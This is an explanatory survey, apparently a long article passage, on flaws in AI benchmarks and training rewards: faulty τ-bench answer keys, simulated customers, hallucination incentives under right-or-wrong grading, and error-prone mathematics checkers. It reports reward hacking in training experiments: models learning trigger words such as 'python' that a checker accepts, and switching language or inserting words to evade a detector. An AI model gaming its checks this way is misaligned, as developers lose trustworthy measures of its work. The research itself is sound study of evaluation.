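The other eight disagreements were false rejections. Vaghasiya and colleagues give an example in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what their other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all the right changes and answered $708, the total for the two remaining reservations. The checker was looking for "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling. (The example comes from an audit of retail tasks but concerns flights, so there is a slip somewhere. The team was also promoting a rival benchmark.)

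The original airline tasks had more serious problems. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. A companion page, Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, presents the other 26 and lists the reasons for dropping the 24, including wrong passenger details, answers that break the airline's own rules, and flights on past dates.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, corrected τ-bench's retail and airline domains for Amazon and released the result as τ-bench Verified. They found that the answer key for one retail task included exchanging an item for an identical one, which the rulebook forbids. The key for an airline task included a $150 certificate for a customer whose flight was delayed. They read the rulebook as allowing this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer didn't want, so they changed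 the right answer to no certificate.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, considers that rule ambiguous. The rule lets the agent offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling", which could be a condition or just the usual order of events. Agents mostly took it as a condition and withheld the certificate. On one task that depends on this rule, three models failed all 12 attempts between them.

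Cao found seven airline tasks in τ²-bench that depend on unclear rules. Two of them involve basic economy tickets. The rulebook forbids changes to these flights but lets any customer upgrade to a better cabin, and it doesn't cover customers who upgrade so that they can then make a change. These are the success rates over four attempts per task:

| Model | Seven tasks with unclear rules | Other 43 airline tasks |
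|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-5, the strongest model, lost the most, which Cao takes as a sign that the tasks aren't simply harder. Seven tasks are too few to be sure, but GPT-5 also tried workarounds most often, and a workaround passes only if the person who wrote the answer key happened to approve of it.

Among the later repairs, Cao counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, including all seven of these, but none to the rulebook. Of two tasks that depend on the same upgrade rule, one now allows the workaround and the other refuses it, with extra instructions to the simulated customer to make each answer fit. One more sentence in the rulebook would have settled both, but a checker can't decide whether to allow the workaround. Somebody at the airline would have to do that.

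Audits that start from failed attempts may also miss false acceptances. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes one method in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the transcript, rulebook and answer key for failed attempts and look for faults in the task. This method can find many undeserved failures but no undeserved passes.

### Stopping when nothing works

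An agent can pass by doing nothing when the rules forbid the request. But if the request is allowed and the tools are broken, an agent that rightly stops fails.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, deliberately made the tools in τ²-bench and other benchmarks fail. In some attempts the agent could recover by trying again, and in others it had to switch to an equivalent tool. In the rest, every route stayed blocked, so the right response was to stop and hand the customer to a human. The answer key still listed the job as completed, so an agent that stopped and explained the problem would fail, just like one that falsely told the customer the job was done.

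The team therefore left the impossible attempts out of its scored tests. It used them in training, but supplied written guidance on when to stop instead of a reward for stopping, because it feared that a reward would teach the agent to give up too early. That fear is reasonable, since giving up already scores well on the airline tasks.

Training improved the score on attempts where success was possible. When tools failed, a small model's pass rate on 402 retail tasks it hadn't trained on rose from 20.1% to 26.4%, without that guidance at test time. With working tools, the rate stayed at about 64%. A language model played the customer throughout, so these figures can't show whether people would have noticed a difference.

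### Newer versions

Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of test results, lists τ²-bench as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes well between the best models. But not every model scores near the top. Chen and colleagues measured MiniMax-M2.5 at 91% on the telecom tasks but only 65% on retail and 68% on airline.

Sierra has responded with harder tasks. In τ³-bench it added a banking service whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The best model at release, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. By May 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% without that help, according to ZenML (2026). Sierra also added spoken calls. With realistic noise and interruptions, the voice agents it tested passed 26–38% of the tasks, compared with about 85% for the best text agents.

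*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can build a customer-service agent from a company's records and a client's requirements. The best system, Claude Opus 5 working in the programming tool Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of their test conversations. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (October 2026) gives the simulated customers emotions. Its developers had to correct 101 of its 580 tasks before release, so writing reliable answer keys is evidently still difficult.

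### People in place of the simulated customer

All these scores depend on how a language model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so two agents' scores are comparable only if both agents faced the same simulated customer.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 retail tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had passed in all five. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the 50% average for the simulated runs, but there were large differences in both directions at individual levels of difficulty. The agent passed 30.8% of attempts at the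 tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of attempts at the tasks it had passed in three of the five simulated runs.

Chance explains part of this. An agent that passes a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks would probably also have looked easier in a second set of simulated runs.

The agent also served some people worse than others, which a benchmark with one simulated customer can't detect. It succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, though only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were in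 that age range.

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 451 people, all 165 original tasks and a newer agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. People were terser and less helpful. They sent messages of three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In the air purifier task, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", couldn't identify the order and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences and finished in three turns.

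Simulated customers probably make agents look better than they are, but human role-players also introduce error. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with each kind of customer and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. The human participants could misread their brief or carry out only part of it, as the Cambridge group's paid callers had. A real customer has no brief to follow, so if she decides to keep one of the items, the agent should let her.

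It is also hard to make the simulation more lifelike. Zhou and colleagues told one model to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as they wanted, but expressed too much uncertainty, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### The score and the customer's opinion

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the person playing the customer whether the agent had completed the task. People said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the attempts that failed the database check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the attempts that passed. If both figures treat partial success the same way, people were about as likely to report success after a failed attempt as after a passed one. The association between the score and people's verdicts was 0.168, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

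The score was no better at predicting how people felt about the service. They rated its efficiency, smoothness and overall quality nearly the same whether the attempt had passed or failed, and were almost equally willing to use the agent again.

This doesn't mean that the checker was wrong in 70.6% of the failures. Customers can't see the database, so they may think the agent issued a refund when it didn't. They may also be happy with a refund that the shop's rules forbid, which is a failure for the shop. When people said that the agent had refused their request because of company rules and explained why, 81% of those attempts passed, as they should if the refusals were correct. But the study also used the original tasks with their faulty answer keys, so some of the disagreement must come from the checker.

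Experts could distinguish between these explanations by examining the conversations that the customer and the checker scored differently. They would still be studying only one agent and people acting out a brief with no money at stake. There is very little evidence that an agent with a higher τ-bench score gives real customers better results. Sierra deploys agents for real businesses and could compare their scores with repeat calls or with refunds that staff later had to correct, but its announcement of τ³-bench doesn't include such a comparison.

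## Factual answers graded right or wrong

An agent could pass the impossible airline tasks in τ-bench by doing nothing. Most tests of factual knowledge have the opposite fault, because they give no credit for declining to answer. A language model asked for a stranger's birthday gets zero for replying "I don't know", the same score as for a wrong date. Researchers call a plausible falsehood, such as an invented birthday, a *hallucination*.

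The grader for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI writes in *Introducing SimpleQA* that a model should ideally answer as many questions correctly as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. But people often quote only the share of correct answers, which doesn't show how many of the remaining questions the model got wrong and how many it didn't attempt.

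### Why guessing pays

Replying to a question involves a choice between two options, to answer or to abstain. Write p for the chance that the model's best answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected rewards are

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0.

Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero. Even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. This holds even if the grader never makes a mistake (the next section covers graders that do).

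Training on this reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, also encourages guessing. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, of which five abstain, two are wrong and one is a lucky guess. The average reward is 0.125. Only the lucky guess scores above it, so training makes guessing more likely and discourages each abstention as much as each wrong answer. Abstentions always score 0, so they can never score above the average.

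### A penalty for wrong answers

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1, and that abstaining still earns 0. The expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. So t is the confidence a model should have before it answers.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 from answering, so it should answer. With a 70% chance it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for this case as 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

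The same rule appears on several scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies every score by 1 − t, so at a threshold of 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Cursor's reward for code suggestions used this rule with a threshold of 25%. A common choice is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. Examiners have used penalties for wrong answers for decades, including in India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

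The rule only supplies an incentive. To follow it, a model also needs a reasonable estimate of p.

### Benchmarks that favour guessers

Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading helps to explain why hallucinations persist. Learning to predict text leaves a model producing some falsehoods. Later training should remove many of these, partly by teaching the model to abstain, but developers compare models by their scores on well-known benchmarks. Of ten influential benchmarks that the team examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below an answer containing factual errors. A model that starts abstaining when unsure will therefore usually score lower. The team proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold t in each question, because one more specialised hallucination test would have little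 influence alongside all the others.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's announcement of the paper, compares two of its models on SimpleQA:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older model, o4-mini, is two percentage points more accurate than the newer one but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, the newer model scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0, higher than both models.

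These models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the table can't isolate the effect of guessing. A later experiment comes closer because it changed only the instructions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the plain questions, and it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When they told it never to abstain, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Measured by accuracy alone, the second result is better, even though it added nearly ten wrong answers for each extra right one.

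The team also tried to reduce hallucinations by having a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With GPT-5, this raised the score under a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28 but lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. The same happened with leading models from Google, xAI and Anthropic. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change in all four cases. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how often developers have acted on it.

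### Other causes of false answers

One objection is that models would produce falsehoods under any grading scheme. Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which predicts text well will generate some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. Errors in the training text cause more mistakes, as do weaknesses of the model, such as reading text in chunks, which makes it harder to count the Ds in a word.

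Later training can also add overconfidence without any right-or-wrong grading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes this to training on human preferences, which can reward confident replies whether or not they are correct. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, provides some evidence for this from four families of open models. During preference training, the gap between their confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

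So changing the benchmarks wouldn't remove the sources of error. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are still avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That is right in principle, but abstaining on the right questions depends heavily on how good the model's confidence estimates are.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence, q, and rewarded both. They scored the confidence with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between q and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The full reward was

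reward = c − (q − c)².

An answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − (0.8 − 1)² = 0.96 if right and 0 − (0.8 − 0)² = −0.64 if wrong.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, and that reward is p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

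The second property is easy to lose. If the Brier score were the whole reward, a model could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Keeping the reward for correctness but replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score, another standard measure, causes a similar problem. A model with a 50% chance of being right would then average −0.19 for an honest attempt and 0 for the same deliberate error.

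Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked what it needed. They measured *calibration error* by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

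| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. In a separate run on mathematics problems, accuracy was 72.7% with the term and 72.9% without it, while calibration error was 0.10 with the term and 0.26 without it.

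The binary reward also reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, from 0.53 to 0.37, but a model that always stated 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time would also have an error of 0.37. The trained model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On the six other tests, its calibration got worse.

A designer can also keep the binary reward and train a second model to judge the first one's answers. This reduced the calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other datasets, nearly as low as with the Brier term, but it requires running two large models. With either method, the error is still large on unfamiliar questions, at 0.21 even with the Brier term.

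The Brier term also doesn't teach a model to abstain. A guess with a 1% chance of being right, labelled with that confidence, has an expected reward slightly above zero, so somebody has to decide whether to show it to the user. A model could give only wrong answers, each marked 0% confident, and be perfectly calibrated, as Kalai and colleagues note, but some users would ignore the labels.

### Whether models respond to the penalty

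Several experiments in 2026 tested whether giving credit for abstention changes what models do. The simplest approach is to state the scoring rule in the question. When Kalai and colleagues did this with their four leading models, all of them abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each still gave so many wrong answers that it would have scored higher by always abstaining.

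Moon ran a more thorough test on 12 versions of smaller open models. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points, when it should have raised it. The explicit option to abstain had changed the models' behavior, and the size of the penalty had not. Someone who looked only at the increase from 20% to 91% would probably have concluded that the penalty worked.

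Training can do more than instructions to get a model to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. Training one model to follow whatever threshold it is given is harder. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds correctly answered more questions at lower thresholds, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But both versions went back to answering more than 90% of questions when the prompt also said "Keep your reply to a few words."

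Too much credit for abstaining causes the opposite failure. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on school mathematics, where it was right about 70% of the time when it answered. On average, then, "I don't know" earns more than answering once its credit exceeds 70% of the reward for a right answer, which is equivalent to a penalty of about 2.3. In runs with less credit than that, the model kept answering. When the credit was far enough above that threshold, every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the problems, so it was abstaining on many that it could have solved. A model that stops attempting problems also stops improving, because it loses the practice that would make it more accurate and raise its average reward for answering.

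Another option is to take the decision to abstain away from the model. The model always produces an answer and an estimate of its chance of being right, and an ordinary program withholds any answer whose estimate falls below the threshold. In Moon's tests this let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The method needs questions with known answers to correct the model's estimates. When Moon applied a correction made on one set of trivia questions to another set, the system scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than one that always abstained.

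### Choosing a threshold for users

Even a model that followed every stated threshold would need to be told which one to use. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues observe that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. Ideally the penalty would match the harm, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the question states it. That works for a benchmark, but they acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in other settings.

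Some users would also rather have a doubtful answer than none. Someone trying to remember the name of a film can check a guess in seconds, so a confidence threshold of 10% might suit her. That threshold would be dangerously low for a question about the dose of a medicine. WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks that might give some credit for abstaining, uses real users' chats. It scores a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6 out of 10, and a reply that doesn't help solve the problem 3 or 4. Kalai and colleagues treat this as an encouragement to guess, but for some of those chats it may reasonably reflect what the user would prefer.

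Kalai, Damani and Moon all scored their models on sets of questions, so we can't tell from their results whether people given more abstentions end up with fewer false beliefs or look elsewhere for an answer. Users' immediate reactions can't settle this either, because people tend to dislike even appropriate refusals, as Meta found with its heart emojis, and may not notice a false birthday. Testing it would require giving people versions with different thresholds and checking later what they believed or did.

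A model can also give a less precise answer instead of guessing or refusing. If it can't give the exact date of a birthday, it may still be able to answer "sometime in autumn", which could be true and useful. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves no proper place for such an answer.

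## Mathematics answers scored by automatic checkers

A penalty for wrong answers works only if the grader can tell which answers are wrong. Most mathematics exercises have one right answer, but people and models can write it in many ways, so automatic checkers reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. These mistakes can slow training or, in some cases, ruin it.

### From a worked solution to a 1 or a 0

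Researchers call training on rewards that a program computes *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Several of the agents in earlier sections learned this way. Suppose the problem is to find the probability of drawing a red ball from a bag with three red balls and three blue ones, and the reference answer is 1/2. Training goes as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions, say eight, and marks a final answer in each.
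2. The checker extracts the final answer and ignores the working.
3. It compares the answer with the reference and pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. Training favours the attempts that beat their group's average.

If two of the eight attempts match, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted attempt has an advantage of +1.7 and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.6.

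Suppose one of the rejected attempts ended in "0.5". A checker that compares text character by character does not match it to "1/2", so this attempt also gets −0.6, and training discourages its sound reasoning along with its notation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3. Designers can add rules for fractions and decimals, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points out that even careful rules miss cases such as 180 minutes for 3 hours or 90° for 0.5π.

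A designer can instead use a language model to judge whether two answers agree. The model would probably accept "0.5", "one half" and "50%" as the same answer. But it might also accept a wrong answer, such as 1/3, if the solution is tidy and confidently worded.

### How often checkers are wrong

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four configurations of widely used checkers on answers whose correctness was not in doubt. Starting from 4,990 reference answers, Xin rewrote each in ways that cannot change its meaning, for example by adding a space or converting a fraction to a decimal. Any rejection is then a proven false rejection. (LaTeX, in the table, is the notation that mathematicians use to type formulas.)

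| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Comparison as text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. For example, both settings of Math-Verify accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction when a full stop followed it. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

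The exact range depends on the scoring method, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of notation it is meant to handle. The text normaliser's score therefore leaves out the 2,062 unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. If every checker is scored on all 31,266 rewrites, the published counts imply about 87% for the normaliser and 42% for the lowest-scoring version of Math-Verify. None of these figures measures the share of a real model's answers that a checker would reject, since models don't use all these notations equally often.

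Xin also tried answers that were wrong by exactly one, a common mistake in counting problems. Three of the checkers rejected all of them. The one that compares numbers allows an error of 0.01%, so it rejected them when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was above.

Model judges, unlike rule-based checkers, tend to accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports a test by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

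The survey also cites an exception, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Rules do much worse outside mathematics, where they accepted only 35–58% of right answers to general science questions.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Write A for the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts and R for the share of right attempts that it rejects. Suppose that both kinds of error occur at random. A right attempt then earns 1 − R on average and a wrong one earns A. The difference is

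J = (1 − R) − A = 1 − A − R.

(This J is a standard measure called Youden's index, not the average reward that an earlier section wrote as J.)

If the model is right with probability p, the average reward is p(1 − R) + (1 − p)A, which simplifies to A + Jp. Compared with that average,

a right attempt earns (1 − R) − (A + Jp) = J(1 − p)

a wrong attempt earns A − (A + Jp) = −Jp.

With a perfect checker, J is 1 and these figures become 1 − p and −p. Random errors multiply both by J. As long as J is positive, right attempts still score higher on average than wrong ones, but by a smaller margin. Many training methods then divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

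Take a model that solves a problem 30% of the time, and suppose the error rates from MATH-500 apply:

| | Perfect checker | Rule-based checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, right attempt | 1 | 0.896 | 0.838 |
| Average reward, wrong attempt | 0 | 0 | 0.336 |
| J | 1 | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| J divided by standard deviation | 2.18 | 2.02 | 1.00 |

Of the attempts the judge accepts, 48% are wrong. Training would still favour right answers, but a little less than half as strongly as with a perfect checker.

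By the same arithmetic, letting the judge overturn any rejection by the rules would recover many right answers but also accept 33.6% of the wrong ones. J could then be at most 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the rules alone. Cai and colleagues take a more cautious approach, in which a small model rechecks some of the rejected answers to estimate how often the rules are wrong, and the training procedure adjusts for that rate.

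In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled a whole training run. In their model, the share of wrong attempts shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays constant if J is zero and grows until wrong attempts dominate if J is negative. As long as J is positive, random errors affect how fast the model learns but not the final outcome. They also trained a model to write Python programs using a reward with random errors, and performance switched from improving to deteriorating at about J = 0.

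The theory also implies that the last stage of learning can become very slow if the checker sometimes rejects right answers. After a long training time t, the share of wrong attempts falls in proportion to 1/t with these false rejections, compared with 1/t² without them. Halving the remaining errors therefore takes twice as much total training, rather than about 1.4 times as much. When nearly every attempt is right, a reward of 0 reliably identifies a mistake if the checker makes no false rejections, but otherwise most zeros go to right answers.

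Real training runs stop long before the end point described in theory, so slower learning can produce a worse model when the training budget is fixed. In the Python experiment, the model reached about 15–16% accuracy when the rewards had random errors with J = 0.3, compared with 20.8% when the rewards were clean.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The calculation assumed that the model cannot change its chance of benefiting from an error. But if a checker always accepts answers containing a certain word, the model can learn to write that word.

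Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so the team could put chosen errors into the reward and still track true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, two open models, with these results:

| Error in the checker | Qwen: answers correct | OLMo: answers correct |
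|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

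A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points. When the checker instead accepted every answer containing the word "python", Qwen performed far worse after training than before it.

The two trigger words had such different effects because of what a model wrote after them. A model that opened with "Certainly" could still do the sum properly, but one that wrote "python" tended to produce program code and then make up the output. One such attempt at the sum above answered −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637.

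To compare triggers, Egashira and colleagues took the untrained model's attempts that contained a given phrase and averaged the advantages they would have had under a perfect checker. They call this average the phrase's *conditional advantage*. It is negative if attempts with the phrase are right less often than others. The phrase "reason step by" had a conditional advantage of −0.13 and appeared in 12.8% of attempts, and rewarding it drove accuracy down to about 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of attempts, and accuracy reached 89% when it was rewarded. The model probably learned to solve most problems before it learned to use the rarer phrase, and by then using the phrase added little reward.

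A checker's initial error rate therefore poorly predicts the damage. The team also tried accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, which lets through fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides. But the results were worse, apparently because the reward now pushed the model to overshoot or undershoot consistently.

The loophole did less harm when it was unreliable. When the "python" error occurred only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. At that rate, a wrong answer containing the word earned 0.5 on average, so a model that could solve more than half the problems earned more by solving them. When the error occurred 80% of the time, it delayed training substantially but did not cause complete collapse.

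Systematic false rejections mostly caused delay, because the model could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Its score recovered, but the score did not reflect that its correct solutions would be useless to a user who reads only English. OLMo instead learned to evade the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

Using a perfect checker on every tenth step mostly rescued the runs that had stalled, but the team had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the models still used the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

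These errors were artificial and the task was simple, but real model judges have comparable weaknesses. Cai and colleagues note that superficial features of a response can lead a judge to approve a wrong answer. Judges that do well on a fixed test can also fail in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a judge trained to check answers was more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, but after about 450 training steps its rewards diverged from the model's true performance. Retraining a judge on known weaknesses can remove most of them, although the survey describes a case in which a new search then found others.

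### Tolerance in some studies, collapse in others

Many of the conflicting results come from studies of different kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. This makes J equal to 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When they reversed 50%, J was zero and the model failed to learn, as the theory predicts.

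Wrong answer keys do more lasting harm if the wrong answers are the model's own. In another experiment in the survey, such keys lowered accuracy steadily as their share increased, by 9.0 points on MATH-500 when they replaced all the right ones. Each bad key rewards one particular mistake that the model is already prone to, which is probably easier to learn than the scattered mistakes that a reversed reward encourages.

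Training settings also matter. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that even random errors lower the final success rate when training includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In their analysis, learning stops where

final odds of success = original odds × e^(J/(βσ)).

Here β is the weight of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the model starts with a 30% success rate, β is 1 and the checker has the judge's error rates from above, the success rate settles at about 55%, while a perfect checker would raise it to nearly 100%. With β at 0.1, the success rate ends above 99.9% with either checker. So the penalty can explain a large permanent loss only if β is large. The team's experiments showed losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, but those runs also had a fixed length and left out a common limit on the size of each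 update. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points.

More computation doesn't always close the accuracy gap caused by reward errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small models on school mathematics with random errors in the reward, and the gap persisted even as the models were given more attempts per question. This doesn't refute Rad and colleagues, whose prediction concerns longer training rather than more attempts. The two studies disagree about which error is worse. False rejections did more damage in the school mathematics, while false acceptances did more in the Python experiment at the same J.

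J also doesn't fully predict how random errors affect training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of rewards, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, nearly as much as the 29.1 it gained from correct ones, even though a model should learn nothing from rewards with J = 0. Researchers still dispute the reason. The model may have already seen the test, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each. A good score after training on bad rewards is thus weak evidence that the rewards were good enough. This affects much of the field, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

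### Right answers from bad reasoning

Even a perfect comparison of final answers misses faults in the working. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 13/36 into 1/6. A checker that reads only the final answer gives full reward for the 1/4 and so reinforces the faulty method.

*FAPO* studies attempts like this, in which the model guesses or skips steps but reaches the right answer. These attempts help the model improve quickly early in training, presumably because they are easier to produce than full solutions, but the model also learns the unreliable habits of guessing and skipping steps. Those habits matter more to a student learning the method than to someone who only needs the answer.

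Designers can reward each step instead, but they usually need a model to judge the steps, and it may respond to style. In one experiment that the survey cites, 43% of the reward gained by training against such a judge disappeared when researchers rephrased the solutions. Formal proof checkers such as Lean avoid this problem by verifying every step mechanically. But they confirm only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement matches the original problem.

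### Testing a checker before training

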